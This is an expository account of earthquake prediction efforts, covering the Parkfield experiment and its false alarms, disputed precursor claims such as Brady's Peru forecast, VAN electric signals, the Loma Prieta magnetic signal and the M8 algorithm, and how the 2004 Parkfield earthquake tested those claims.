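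Many of the alerts had ordinary causes. In its log of alerts, the USGS attributed several creep signals to rain, and it was raining in March 1991 when two creepmeters recorded 5 millimeters of movement in 16 hours and set off the first B alert. The USGS also repeatedly noted a "familiar combination" on Middle Mountain, where the water level in a well 400 meters from the fault changed whenever the fault crept nearby. This happened several times a year. From 1988 the scientists often did not raise the alert level for it, although researchers elsewhere had reported similar changes in wells as precursors.

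The second A alert came on Sunday, November 14, 1993, after a magnitude 4.8 earthquake beneath Middle Mountain, the largest in a swarm of about 25. Scientists put the chance of a strong earthquake within 72 hours at one in three, then lowered it to one in eight on Monday, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Geologists Downgrade Earthquake Risk*. Creep, strain and water levels were normal. Again no magnitude 6 earthquake followed. By the newspaper's count, published that week, authorities had issued 11 notices of possible earthquakes or volcanic activity in California since 1982, and none of the events had occurred in the stated time.

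Seismologists later recognized the November earthquake as a repeat of earlier ones in 1934, 1939 and 1956. The 1934 earthquake struck 55 hours before that year's mainshock, but no mainshock followed the other three. A rate of one in four is close to the probability the scientists announced, though four cases are too few to establish a rate.

Together, the alerts provide a rough test of the official probabilities, which were at least 2.8% for a level C alert, 11% for B and 37% for A. Using these minimum values and assuming the alerts were independent, the chance that no magnitude 6 earthquake would follow any of the 42 C, four B and two A alerts was about 8%. The true chance was higher because many alerts came close together. Still, the result is some evidence that the probabilities were too high, as Michael and Jones concluded using a different method.

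### The quiet period that never happened

From 1986, two research groups noticed that earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more had become less frequent around Parkfield. Some seismologists considered such a lull, called quiescence, a precursor. Max Wyss and colleagues argued that a lull of a year and a half had preceded a magnitude 3.7 earthquake in August 1986, and that a lull of about four and a half years would probably precede the much larger mainshock. They therefore expected the mainshock around 1990 and no later than March 1992.

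Other measurements seemed to agree. Wyss and colleagues reported that two of the laser lines had been changing length more slowly since September 1986, that the b-value had risen from 1.1 to 1.4, and that earthquakes were occurring about a kilometer deeper. William Stuart of the USGS proposed that the cause was slow slip on a nearly horizontal fault about 10 kilometers deep, which could reproduce the change in the laser measurements. But John Langbein found that the 1986 change in those measurements was significant only at the 80% level and that a clearer one had occurred in 1987.

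The predicted earthquake had not occurred by the end of March 1992. That year USGS seismologists showed that the quiet period was an artifact of changes in how the USGS calculated magnitudes for its catalog, so the failed prediction could not show whether real quiescence precedes earthquakes. Even a small change can produce a convincing lull. If a new method gives magnitudes 0.1 lower and b is 1, the number of earthquakes above a fixed magnitude falls by about 21%, even though the fault's behavior has not changed. USGS staff had warned of this problem before Wyss and colleagues published, but had not yet demonstrated it.

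Some changes at Parkfield were real but remained unexplained. Earthquakes became more frequent in August 1990, even after allowing for the magnitude changes, and returned to their usual rate by mid-1992. In April 1989, electrical measurements and readings from two strainmeters changed at the same time, about a month before an earthquake of around magnitude 4. But the electrical change was about 100 times larger than the strain should have caused. With so many instruments running, some coincidences were also inevitable.

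### Whether to keep watching Parkfield

The prediction window closed on December 31, 1992. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which had endorsed the forecast, had already asked a working group under Bradford Hager of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the experiment. The group concluded that the original model was too simple and that the forecast should have allowed for the model being wrong. Most newer estimates put the chance of the earthquake at about 10% a year, still the highest for any known location in the United States.

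Critics objected to concentrating so many instruments where so few people lived. Since 1989, two earthquakes of about magnitude 7 had struck closer to California's cities, in areas with far fewer instruments. The USGS was also under pressure to move its efforts to places such as the Hayward fault, which runs through the heavily populated east side of San Francisco Bay.

The USGS review answered that nobody yet knew which instruments, if any, could detect a precursor, or therefore which ones to install near a city. Parkfield was one of the few places where seismologists had a good idea where the next rupture would start. It also had years of continuous records, which would show how often a supposed precursor appeared when no earthquake followed. Signals could also be compared across instruments, and one recorded by several would be more credible than one recorded by a single instrument.

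The small savings from closing the experiment were a weaker argument for continuing it. The USGS spent $1.4 million a year internally on Parkfield and about $400,000 on outside researchers. The review estimated that closing the experiment would save only about $600,000, because most of the internal budget paid scientists whom the USGS would employ anyway. But closing it would also have freed those scientists to work on other faults, a benefit the $600,000 does not include.

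The working group also wanted a new alert scale. People took "37%" as a precise figure, and an alert at the highest level sounded like a near certainty even though most such alerts would be false alarms. The group suggested a scale of I to V on which the existing A level would rank second, and called for research into how repeated false alarms affect the public.

It recommended that the USGS keep the experiment at Parkfield and give it high priority, but as a long-term commitment. With a 10% chance of the earthquake each year, there was about a one-in-three chance that another decade would pass without it.

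## Precursor claims put to the test, 1981–2004

While the USGS waited at Parkfield for an earthquake that had not come by 1993, other researchers claimed they could already predict earthquakes elsewhere. Four of these claims drew enough attention for outsiders to examine them closely. One was based on a theory of how rock breaks, and the others on electric signals in the ground, magnetic noise and patterns of small earthquakes.

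### Brady's prediction for Peru

Brian Brady of the US Bureau of Mines studied rock bursts, in which the rock around a deep mine tunnel suddenly shatters. Records from an Idaho mine suggested that tiny cracks became less frequent and seismic waves slowed by 6% to 8% before a burst. Brady believed that rock fails in the same way at every scale, so the same signs should precede a great earthquake. In his theory, stress opens a group of cracks inside a weakened "inclusion zone", small shocks increase and then drop off sharply, and the zone finally collapses. Hough (2010) notes in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* that Brady identified this pattern in the lead-up to the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, but only after the earthquake had happened.

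On October 3, 1974, a magnitude 8.1 earthquake off Lima killed 78 people. Its aftershocks died down abruptly after one of magnitude 7.1 in November, and Brady took the quiet as a sign that a much larger earthquake was on the way. William Spence of the USGS concluded that the offshore fault was capable of one and supported the prediction, whose details kept changing:

| Date of statement | What Brady predicted |
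|---|---|
| August 1977 | Magnitude 8.4 near Lima in late 1980 |
| June 1978 | Magnitude 9.0 to 9.4 in late October or November 1981 |
| May 1980 | A foreshock of 7.5 to 8 in June 1981, then magnitude 9.8 in August 1981 and 8.8 in May 1982 |
| By March 1981 | Two great earthquakes, on August 10 and September 15, 1981 |
| April 1981 | A foreshock of 8.2 to 8.4 on June 28, then a mainshock above 9 |
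| By late June 1981 | The date moved to July 10 |

Most of these versions come from Hough. The seismologist Robert Geller described the May 1980 version in a column reprinted by the Seismological Society of America (1997), and The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* reported the March 1981 version. A magnitude 9.8 earthquake would have released nearly three times as much energy as the largest recorded earthquake, the magnitude 9.5 in Chile in 1960.

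The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council heard Brady on January 26 and 27, 1981, almost four years before it endorsed the Parkfield forecast. Brady presented equations that the council had never seen, compared them to Einstein's field equations, and talked about "cosmological horizons". The chairman, Clarence Allen, stopped the presentation because nobody understood it. On the second day the members pressed for something they could check, and Brady produced a simple equation in which the length of the warning pattern was proportional to the size of the coming earthquake. The pattern before the San Fernando earthquake had lasted about eight years and the one off Peru only seven, yet Brady was predicting a far larger earthquake off Peru. If the Peruvian rupture were just ten times as large as San Fernando's, the equation would require a pattern lasting about 80 years. Brady answered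 that temperature and loading also mattered, but gave no equation that included them.

The council concluded that neither the data nor the theory supported the predicted times, places and magnitudes. Brady complained that the members did not want to hear about an essential part of the theory. Three social scientists who later wrote a book about the affair also blamed scientists' hostility to ideas that challenge accepted ones. The second day was hostile, and one participant asked how the council could know that the prediction did not come from *The Tibetan Book of the Dead*. But the contradiction about the eight years existed regardless of how anyone behaved, and Brady had not published the full theory.

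A supposed earlier success was also weak. In June 1979 Brady wrote that an earthquake of about magnitude 7 was in preparation near the Salton Sea in California. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck about 50 kilometers to the south that October, and Spence called the forecast apparently successful. But the earthquake was smaller than forecast, and with a b-value of 1, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 or more are about four times as common as those of 7 or more.

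Peruvians remained alarmed after the council's verdict. The Peruvian Red Cross had already asked the United States for supplies, including 100,000 body bags, and the request had leaked to the press. John Filson of the USGS flew to Lima in June and found that property prices had collapsed and hotel bookings had fallen to about a third of normal. June 28 passed without an earthquake. Spence had withdrawn support that month, and Brady withdrew the prediction on July 20. Filson had worried that if Brady could keep moving the date, the prediction would eventually come true by chance.

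### Electric signals in Greece

A Greek group led by the physicist Panayiotis Varotsos measured the natural voltage between electrodes buried in the ground and looked for short disturbances, which it called seismic electric signals. According to the group, crystals in the rock emit a current when stress approaches the breaking point. The method is known as VAN, after the initials of Varotsos and his colleagues Alexopoulos and Nomicos.

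The claim also changed. According to Geller's column, Varotsos reported in 1981 that signals appeared a few minutes before every earthquake of magnitude 2.6 or more within 80 kilometers of the observatory. By the mid-1990s the claim covered only earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more, with one or two months' warning. After the Kobe earthquake killed thousands of people in 1995, Japanese supporters argued that VAN could have predicted it.

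In 1996 *Geophysical Research Letters* devoted a special issue to whether the VAN group's predictions from 1987 to 1989 had done better than chance. The group proposed rules for scoring them. An alarm would last 11 days after a single signal, 22 days after a series and about a month after a gradual change in voltage. The predicted magnitude could be wrong by up to 0.7 in either direction, a range in which the smallest earthquakes are about 25 times as common as the largest. The group mentioned distance limits of 30 and 50 kilometers without choosing one.

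Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, applied these rules to 28 predictions. Kagan allowed a distance of 100 kilometers, as an earlier study had, and counted only earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. Seven earthquakes matched an alarm. Kagan then shuffled the earthquakes' dates a million times to see how many matches luck would produce. The result depended on the catalog and on how many aftershocks and foreshocks Kagan removed:

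| Test | Earthquakes matched | Matches expected by luck | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek catalog | 7 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| USGS catalog | 6 | – | 10% to 12% |
| Greek catalog, light removal | 6 | 2.5 | 3.3% |
| Greek catalog, heavier removal | 3 | 2.1 | 35% |
| Alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, no electrical data | 7 | 2.2 | 0.4% |

The last row is the most damaging to VAN. After every magnitude 5 earthquake, Kagan's rule raised an alarm within 30 kilometers for about two weeks, and larger earthquakes set off longer alarms over wider areas. The rule matched as many earthquakes as VAN did, without electrical measurements. Kagan tuned the rule's two settings on the same data, but VAN had about six settings.

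Clustering helped produce the matches on Kagan's list. Four of the seven earthquakes struck within 20 kilometers of one another between May 18 and June 6, 1988. The VAN group issued one of the two alarms matched to these four on May 30, after the first two had already happened. Francesco Mulargia and Paolo Gasperini had reported in 1992 that VAN predictions followed large earthquakes more often than chance would explain. Since the group had no fixed procedure for identifying signals, Kagan suggested that it might have read the records differently during periods of seismic activity.

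Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996) reported the result most favorable to the VAN group in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog*. They counted 67.9% of the predictions as successful within 22 days. Random draws from the earthquake record of 1960 to 1985 succeeded 37.2% of the time on average, and fewer than 0.06% of the random trials did as well as VAN. Removing aftershocks lowered the success rate only to 66.7%. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method"*, welcomed this as an answer to the claim that chance explained their successes.

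It is evidence in VAN's favor, but a prediction that random draws can fulfill more than a third of the time is very loose. The success rate also depends heavily on who counts the successes. In Kagan's test, only five of the 28 alarms (18%) succeeded. Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, explained that evaluators had to fill in missing parts of the hypothesis themselves, and they considered the assessment inconclusive until the VAN group stated the hypothesis in full. Lazaridou and Varotsos (1996), in *Reply to 'The VAN earthquake predictions'*, disagreed, saying that the main question was whether chance could explain the successes and that Aceves and colleagues had already tested this.

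The VAN group and its critics disagreed about what counted as a miss. Some critics counted every unpredicted earthquake of magnitude 4.3 or more, which is 5.0 minus the permitted error of 0.7. The VAN group objected that it had undertaken to predict only earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more.

VAN faced physical as well as statistical objections. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, argued that a method without statistical support should at least be plausible. The signal's location should be reasonably related to the earthquake's, and the signal should have a demonstrated link to stress or strain and also appear during the earthquake itself, when the stress changes most. Jackson judged that VAN met none of these conditions. Kagan did not rule out a weak but real connection between the signals and earthquakes, but showing one would have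 required a prospective test, which the VAN group had not run in the 15 years since its first claim.

### The magnetic signal before Loma Prieta

On October 17, 1989, the magnitude 7.1 Loma Prieta earthquake struck south of San Francisco, 7 kilometers from a magnetic sensor at Corralitos. Fraser-Smith, Bernardi and colleagues (1990), in *Low-frequency magnetic field measurements near the epicenter*, reported four changes in the noise the sensor recorded. A narrow band of noise appeared around September 12. On October 5 the noise rose across almost the whole range of the instrument (0.01 to 10 cycles a second). It dipped at some frequencies the day before the earthquake, then rose to an exceptional level at the lowest frequencies about three hours before the earthquake. A second system, 52 kilometers away at Stanford University, recorded nothing unusual, but it covered only higher frequencies.

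The team suggested that these changes might have been precursors. Other researchers proposed that water moving through the fault zone could have generated electric currents and hence a magnetic field, or that stress had made the rock a better conductor. USGS reports described the noise as possibly significant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Detail Possible Precursors to Loma Prieta Earthquake*. By 2008, more than 200 publications had cited the 1990 paper or its sequel. It also helped inspire satellite searches and QuakeFinder, a private network that had 165 magnetic stations by 2016, according to Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors*.

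Nearly everyone had studied only the data from September and October 1989. For *On the reported magnetic precursor of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake* (2009), Thomas, Love and Johnston obtained 21 months of data and the station's logbook. The sensor was a coil in which a changing magnetic field induced a small voltage. A series of amplifiers boosted the voltage, and a computer stored half-hour averages for nine frequency bands. A fault in one amplifier could therefore affect every band.

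In the longer record, the noise level jumped several times, sometimes months before or after the earthquake and often after a gap in the data. The noise was highest in June and early July 1990, when there was no large earthquake. On July 10 a technician replaced an amplifier, and the noise returned to about its early 1989 level.

Thomas and colleagues also compared Corralitos with an observatory at Kakioka, Japan, more than 8,000 kilometers away. Magnetic activity from the upper atmosphere affects the whole Earth, so readings at the two stations should rise and fall together. The readings were correlated at the 99% significance level even during most of the noisy period from October 5 to the earthquake. Much of the supposed signal was therefore ordinary global activity that the Corralitos equipment had amplified too much. A station at Fresno, 201 kilometers from the epicenter, recorded no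 jump in noise.

The test signal could not reveal this kind of fault, since it also stayed steady during the noisy weeks of 1990, but its constancy had given the operators good reason to trust the sensor. The explanation is still an inference, because nobody examined the amplifier in 1989 and the station had not stored the original voltages. Thomas and colleagues could not explain why the September noise switched between two neighboring frequency bands about every 12 hours, though they suspected an artificial cause. The other jumps undermine the precursor claim whatever caused them, because anyone using the sensor to issue alarms would have issued several false ones.

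A year before the reanalysis appeared, Fraser-Smith (2008) had argued that four groups had reported similar signals before four large earthquakes, in Alaska, Armenia, California and Guam. But Thomas, Love and colleagues (2009), in *On the reported magnetic precursor of the 1993 Guam earthquake*, found that the magnetic changes reported before the Guam earthquake were part of normal global activity.

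Fraser-Smith's own measurements during the Northridge earthquake of January 1994 were better designed. He used two identical stations in southern California and subtracted the farther one's readings from the nearer one's, which removes most atmospheric noise. He found no signal related to the earthquake, but pointed out that its magnitude was below 7. The subtraction still left unexplained fluctuations in all nine bands throughout the month, so a similar fluctuation could easily have come just before an earthquake by chance.

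The original team did not accept the criticism. In *Comment on "Natural magnetic disturbance fields, not precursors"*, Fraser-Smith, McGill and Bernardi (2011) rejected another critic's view that they had recorded natural disturbances. Fraser-Smith, McPhee and colleagues (2013) responded to Thomas and colleagues in *Comments on "On the reported magnetic precursor"*. The signal remains well known, and *A Critical Review of Ground Based Observations of Earthquake Precursors* (2021) lists it as a "classical" case study.

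### M8 and the California prediction of 2004

Vladimir Keilis-Borok and colleagues in Moscow looked for precursors in earthquake catalogs, where faulty amplifiers were not a concern. Their work belonged to a line of research from the 1970s that, as Zhuang and Sornette describe, searched for patterns marking "times of increased probability". The best-known result was the M8 algorithm, which looks for magnitude 8 earthquakes as follows:

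1. It divides an earthquake zone into overlapping circles about 1,300 kilometers across.
2. Every six months it calculates seven numbers for each circle. They measure how many earthquakes there are, how far that number departs from the long-term trend, how tightly the earthquakes cluster and how many aftershocks they have.
3. If at least six of the seven become unusually high within three years, it declares an alarm that lasts five years.

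The method assumes that seismic activity increases across a large region before a great earthquake. An alarm covering such a large region is of little use for evacuation, but it can be tested. The developers published the rules and began a prospective test in 1992. Over the next six years, five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more struck around the Pacific, all within areas under alarm. The alarms covered 36% of the space and time, with each place weighted by its earthquake rate, so the chance of catching all five by luck was 0.36⁵, or 0.6%.

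This was the best prospective result of any method described here, but a version for magnitude 7.5 and above predicted only 10 of 19 earthquakes, with alarms covering 40% of the monitored space and time. A result that good would occur by chance about 19% of the time. The calculation also assumed that earthquakes are spread evenly over time, and five successes are too few to show that M8 detected more than ordinary clustering.

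In the early 2000s Keilis-Borok, by then at the University of California, Los Angeles, led a team with a new method intended to give warnings months rather than years ahead. The team first looked for a chain of small earthquakes that had recently spread across a long distance, then checked whether the area around the chain had shown M8-like patterns over the previous few years. The team counted two early successes, a magnitude 8.1 earthquake off Hokkaido in September 2003 and a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at San Simeon, California, that December.

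It then predicted an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more by September 5, 2004, in an area of about 32,000 square kilometers in the southern California desert. California's evaluation council considered the method a legitimate approach but did not think the evidence justified special public measures. No such earthquake occurred. The next notable earthquake in California, at Parkfield on September 28, was outside the predicted area, after the deadline and below magnitude 6.4.

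The prediction was clear and hard to fulfill by luck. At the rate the National Academies panel had given in 1976, all of southern California would have had about a 6% chance of such an earthquake in eight months. A single false alarm could not settle whether the method worked, and the team continued to issue predictions. In 2010 Jeremy Zechar and Jiancang Zhuang scored the team's predictions to date. The predictions showed significant skill when the two early successes were included, but did slightly worse than the baseline without them. Zechar and Zhuang doubted that those two should count, because the team had not fully specified them before the earthquakes.

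### The international review of precursors

Around 1990 the International Association of Seismology and Physics of the Earth's Interior asked researchers to nominate their best precursors for review. Max Wyss, who had predicted an earthquake at Parkfield by March 1992, led the effort. Reviewers wanted a precise definition of the anomaly and a plausible connection to stress or strain in the crust. The anomaly was supposed to appear on more than one instrument or at more than one site, and its strength was supposed to be related to the distance from the earthquake. Researchers also had to discuss false alarms and misses.

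By 1997 the panel had considered 40 nominations and placed five on a "preliminary list" of significant precursors. Two were types of foreshock activity, one was a lull before strong aftershocks, and the other two were changes in groundwater radon and groundwater level. Two of the five were based on a single case each. Since researchers nominated their own strongest examples, an acceptance rate of one in eight is low. Acceptance meant only that a past anomaly was well documented, and nobody had shown that any of the five could be used to issue successful alarms.

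### The argument that earthquakes cannot be predicted

In 1997 Geller, Jackson, Kagan and Mulargia published *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* in *Science*. They argued, as Geller does in his column, that researchers had searched for more than a century without finding a reliable precursor, and had repeatedly mistaken noise for signals and adjusted their rules after the fact.

The paper's theoretical part explains why the search might never succeed. The crust is always close to failure, a condition physicists call self-organized criticality. Small ruptures therefore start all the time, and most stop quickly. Whether one keeps growing depends on the stress and strength of the rock over a large volume, including details too fine to measure. If large and small earthquakes start in the same way, nothing distinguishes them beforehand. With a b-value of 1, only about one in 1,000 earthquakes of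 magnitude 4 or more reaches magnitude 7. Even if a forecaster knew exactly when and where the next magnitude 4 rupture would begin, they would have almost no idea whether it would become a disaster.

Geller argued on practical grounds that closing factories and evacuating cities would be worthwhile only if predictions were right at least half the time, to within about a day, 50 kilometers and half a magnitude unit. Geller described these figures as rough, and argued that governments would save more lives by spending money on stronger buildings. In a 2022 interview for the Caltech Heritage Project, *Robert J. Geller (BS '73, PhD '77), Seismologist*, Geller added that even if the chance of a great earthquake rose tenfold, one would still be too unlikely on any given day to justify closures or evacuations.

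The record of failed claims strongly supports the conclusion that no known method works. It is weaker evidence about methods nobody has tried, especially since tests like those of the dilatancy theory covered few earthquakes. The theory of growing ruptures is a conjecture. It is consistent with the Gutenberg-Richter law, but so are other models. It is also consistent with the fact that strainmeters recorded nothing before several moderate California earthquakes, though they could have missed a small amount of slow slip. Sensitivity to fine details does not rule out all prediction, since meteorologists can forecast the weather several days ahead even though it is sensitive to them too. Nobody knows whether the equivalent limit for faults is seconds, days or years.

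Wyss replied in *Science* that failure to predict individual earthquakes did not mean they were completely unpredictable. Zhuang and Sornette summarize the reply as a call to measure how predictable earthquakes are. Seiya Uyeda, a Japanese geophysicist who supported VAN, later blamed the pessimism about prediction on conventional seismology and said that progress would require several disciplines. That may be true, but researchers had already looked beyond seismology, to electric and magnetic signals, without finding a reliable method.

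In 1999, *Nature* ran a seven-week online debate on whether the reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was a realistic goal. The moderator, Ian Main, separated four aims that people had often called "prediction": estimating a constant long-term hazard, estimating a hazard that changes with time, forecasting from precursors, and making deterministic predictions precise enough for a planned evacuation. Some contributors thought decades of failure had made deterministic prediction very doubtful. Others said that observations were too limited, and the start of a rupture too poorly understood, to rule it out. A middle group wanted to find out how much could be predicted, since earthquakes are neither regular nor completely random. This position had the most direct evidence, because the rate of aftershocks can be forecast to some extent.

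Geller made a similar distinction in the 2022 interview. He said that all reputable scientists would agree that reliable prediction is impossible with present knowledge, but called the belief that it will always be impossible "speculation about how science will evolve".

Zhuang and Sornette have since expressed the middle group's question as a number. They define the predictability of earthquake times as

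G = E[λ log(λ/m)]

where λ is the rate of earthquakes expected at a given moment from everything that has happened before, m is the long-term average rate and E means the average over time. If the rate never changes, λ always equals m and G is zero. Suppose instead that the rate is ten times the average for 5% of the time, and about half the average otherwise. Dividing G by m then gives 0.83 per earthquake, so a forecaster who knew the changing rate would assign the earthquakes a typical probability about 2.3 times as high as one who knew only the average.

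The true value of G depends on how earthquakes work, which nobody fully knows. If a forecasting model beats the average rate, G is at least as large as that model's gain. A failed model doesn't set an upper limit on G, because a better model might use information the failed one missed.

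## The Parkfield earthquake of 2004

The earthquake that the USGS had expected at Parkfield by 1993 struck at 10:15 a.m. on September 28, 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. The rupture started 8 kilometers beneath Gold Hill, at the southeastern end of the Parkfield stretch, and ran about 20 kilometers northwest to Middle Mountain, according to *Preliminary report on the 28 September 2004, M 6.0 Parkfield, California earthquake* (Langbein, Borcherdt and colleagues, 2005). Strong shaking lasted about ten seconds, according to the USGS's event page, *Magnitude 6.0*. The earthquake injured nobody and did little damage, since few people live in the area.

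### Comparison with the forecast

| | Expected in 1985 | What happened in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The 20 to 25 kilometers that broke in 1966 | The same stretch |
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
| Date | Around the start of 1988, and before 1993 | September 2004 |
| Starting point | Beneath Middle Mountain, at the northwestern end | Beneath Gold Hill, at the southeastern end |
| Direction of rupture | Southeast | Mainly northwest |
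| Foreshock | Possibly magnitude 5, about 17 minutes before | None, even of magnitude 0 |
| Slip | 60 centimeters | 40 to 50 centimeters at most |

The California Integrated Seismic Network, a partnership of the agencies that monitor the state's earthquakes, concluded in *Comparison with the forecast* that the forecast had the right place and size but that its time element "clearly failed". The earthquake came more than eleven years after the window closed and 16.7 years after the date on Bakun and Lindh's line. The formula they used to calculate their 5.2-year margin gives an earthquake at least that late a chance of only about one in 1,000.

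Models that treated the 1934 earthquake like the others did better. A Poisson process with the pre-2004 average interval of 21.9 years gives a 17% chance of waiting 38 years or more, and the lognormal distribution fitted to Parkfield's own five intervals gives 4%. The pooled lognormal distribution gives only 0.2%, which supports Savage's criticism of it.

The direction of the rupture raised doubts about how closely Parkfield's earthquakes repeat. Seismograms of the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes from De Bilt in the Netherlands look almost the same, and seismologists had taken this as evidence that the ruptures were nearly identical. But *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that the 2004 earthquake also looked similar from that distance, even though it ruptured in the opposite direction. Distant seismograms are therefore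 weak evidence that two Parkfield ruptures were alike. Dreger's *2004 Parkfield earthquake* found that the slip in 2004 was partly complementary to the slip in 1966, so the fault did not simply repeat its earlier movement.

The lack of a foreshock was less surprising. Michael and Jones had already considered foreshocks before two of four mainshocks too little evidence to treat Parkfield as special, and the 2004 earthquake made it two of five.

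### What the instruments recorded beforehand

Funding shortages nearly left a gap in the experiment's record. The University of California's borehole seismometers were shut down from June 1998 until early 2001, and the USGS magnetometers received less maintenance, but all seven magnetometers were working when the earthquake struck.

Two weeks after the earthquake, Malcolm Johnston of the USGS gave "a guarded yes" when asked whether the fault had produced a precursor. Strainmeters and sealed wells 600 to 800 feet underground had recorded faint changes in the 24 hours beforehand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Subtle Signs May Have Hinted at Earthquake* (2004). Johnston warned that the changes might be noise, and the full analysis supported that explanation. Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues (2006) reported in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field* that the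 strain rate had changed slightly at a few sites. These changes were not significant and did not have the shape expected from slip building up to a rupture. In the weeks before the earthquake, neither strain nor water pressure accelerated coherently across the sites.

Robert Nadeau of the University of California, Berkeley, had hoped to see a burst of tiny earthquakes in the last few days before the earthquake. Nadeau's seismometers normally recorded two or three a day, but they recorded none in the final three days, and he suggested that the quiet might be a signal. If such shocks came at random at an average rate of two a day, a lull of three days or more would occur about twice a year. At three a day, it would occur about once every seven years. However, small earthquakes cluster, which makes long lulls more common than they would be if the shocks came at random. The lull can't count as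 a precursor without a tally of similar lulls that no large earthquake followed.

Borcherdt, Johnston and colleagues (2006), in *Recordings of the Parkfield 2004 Earthquake on the GEOS Array*, examined recordings from 11 stations between 0.5 and 12 kilometers from the rupture, which included up to 25 seconds of data from before the first waves arrived. They found no precursory strain at a sensitivity of about one part in 100 billion, or one millimeter in 100,000 kilometers.

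The magnetic and electric records provided a direct check on the claims about Loma Prieta and the VAN method. In *Seismomagnetic Effects from the Long-Awaited 28 September 2004 M 6.0 Parkfield Earthquake* (2006), Johnston, Sasai and colleagues analyzed records from the seven magnetometers and a more sensitive station within a few kilometers of the rupture. They corrected that station's readings for upper-atmosphere disturbances using data from a second station farther up the fault. The magnetometers recorded shifts of up to about half a nanotesla during the earthquake and nothing unusual in the month before it. Noise like that reported before Loma Prieta would have been about 50 times the background level, but the sensitive station recorded no rise. It also recorded no electric signals like those the VAN group had described. A signal of 25 millivolts per kilometer, a size the group had reported,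 would have been obvious against a background of less than 0.03.

Loma Prieta was a much larger earthquake, which might explain the difference. The researchers answered that a larger earthquake breaks a longer stretch of fault without necessarily changing the stress more at any one point, so a station so close to the rupture should still have detected a signal. One earthquake without a signal cannot prove that such signals never occur, but it does show that they are not a regular feature of magnitude 6 earthquakes, a size the VAN group had claimed to predict.

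### How much slip the instruments could have missed

Instrument noise could have hidden some slow slip, so "no detectable precursor" only sets an upper limit on it. Johnston and Borcherdt's team calculated that in the last seconds before the earthquake, any slip at its starting point released less than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake would, about 1/500,000 of the mainshock, and came from a patch less than 30 meters across. This limit bears on the argument Geller and colleagues made in 1997. If b is 1, only about one in 6,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2.2 or more reaches magnitude 6, so even a perfect record of the start would have been of little use for prediction unless large earthquakes start differently from small ones.

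The detection limit is higher for slower changes because instruments drift. Roeloffs (2006), in *Evidence for Aseismic Deformation Rate Changes Prior to Earthquakes*, explains that a creepmeter can detect 0.04 millimeters of movement in an hour, but movement over 100 hours must reach 0.2 millimeters to be detected. For a borehole strainmeter that can detect a change of 3 parts in a billion over two hours, the limit over 200 hours is 30 parts in a billion. Its drift behaves like a random walk, which grows with the square root of time, so a change that takes 100 times as long must be ten times as large to be detected.

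According to Roeloffs, strainmeters could have missed slip equivalent to less than a magnitude 3.2 earthquake before the Parkfield earthquake. If that limit applies to slip lasting two hours, slip spread over 200 hours could have reached about magnitude 3.9 without being detected. Even larger slip could have gone undetected if it lasted several months or occurred far below the fault's locked section, where it would have strained the rock around the instruments less.

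These limits still rule out large amounts of slow slip before the earthquake. In August 1985, wells and strainmeters recorded three days of changes before a magnitude 6.1 earthquake at Kettleman Hills, also in central California. Roeloffs estimates that the slow slip behind those changes was equivalent to magnitude 5.4, about 2,000 times as much as the 3.2 limit at Parkfield. Slip of that size near the starting point of the 2004 earthquake would have been unmistakable. Magnitude 6 earthquakes can evidently happen without it, so a warning system that relied on it would miss some of them.

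The result also fits what laboratory friction experiments imply. In fault models that use friction values measured on small samples, the slip before an earthquake lasts seconds or less and stays close to where the earthquake starts. Existing instruments would detect this slip only if the fault had to slip much farther than the laboratory samples before its friction dropped.

Johnston and Borcherdt's team concluded that such a small start "precludes useful prediction of damaging earthquakes". One magnitude 6 earthquake cannot establish this, because great earthquakes might start differently. Roeloffs found credible published accounts of changes before ten earthquakes, several of them above magnitude 8. Most of the slip before these earthquakes seems to have occurred beside or below the part of the fault that later broke. But most earthquakes above magnitude 7.5 had no detectable change beforehand,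 and the deformation rate often changes without an earthquake following.

Borcherdt and colleagues thought that sensors would have to be much closer to where the earthquake started to detect anything. Drillers were still working on a borehole about 5 kilometers long into the fault at Parkfield when the earthquake struck. Even a finished borehole would help only if the next rupture started near it, and the 2004 rupture started at the opposite end of the segment from the 1966 one.

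### Why simple recurrence models failed

In the time-predictable model, the slip in one earthquake determines the time until the next. The slip-predictable model assumes that every earthquake lowers the stress to the same level, so the time since the last earthquake determines how far the fault slips in the next one, but not when it occurs.

The 2004 earthquake fit neither the time-predictable nor the slip-predictable model. At Bakun and Lindh's loading rate of 2.8 centimeters a year, the fault would have regained the 60 centimeters of slip they assumed for 1966 by about 1988, when the time-predictable model predicts the next earthquake. By September 2004 it would have stored 107 centimeters, and the slip-predictable model predicts that all of it would be released. But the slip was no more than 50 centimeters anywhere, and Johnston and Borcherdt's team could fit their strain data with an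 average of only 20 centimeters. Bakun and Lindh's own model failed for the same reason as the time-predictable one. Both assumed that stress could not pass an upper limit, but the fault withstood nearly twice the loading that should have broken it.

Researchers looked for outside influences that could reconcile the time-predictable model with the timing of the 2004 earthquake. The Coalinga earthquake of 1983 may have relieved some of the stress at Parkfield, but Harris and Arrowsmith estimate that any resulting delay was a few years at most. Researchers also proposed that the great earthquakes of 1857 and 1906 had changed the loading of the fault, so that the intervals between Parkfield earthquakes would gradually lengthen. That fits the last two intervals, of 32 and 38 years, but not the 12-year interval before them.

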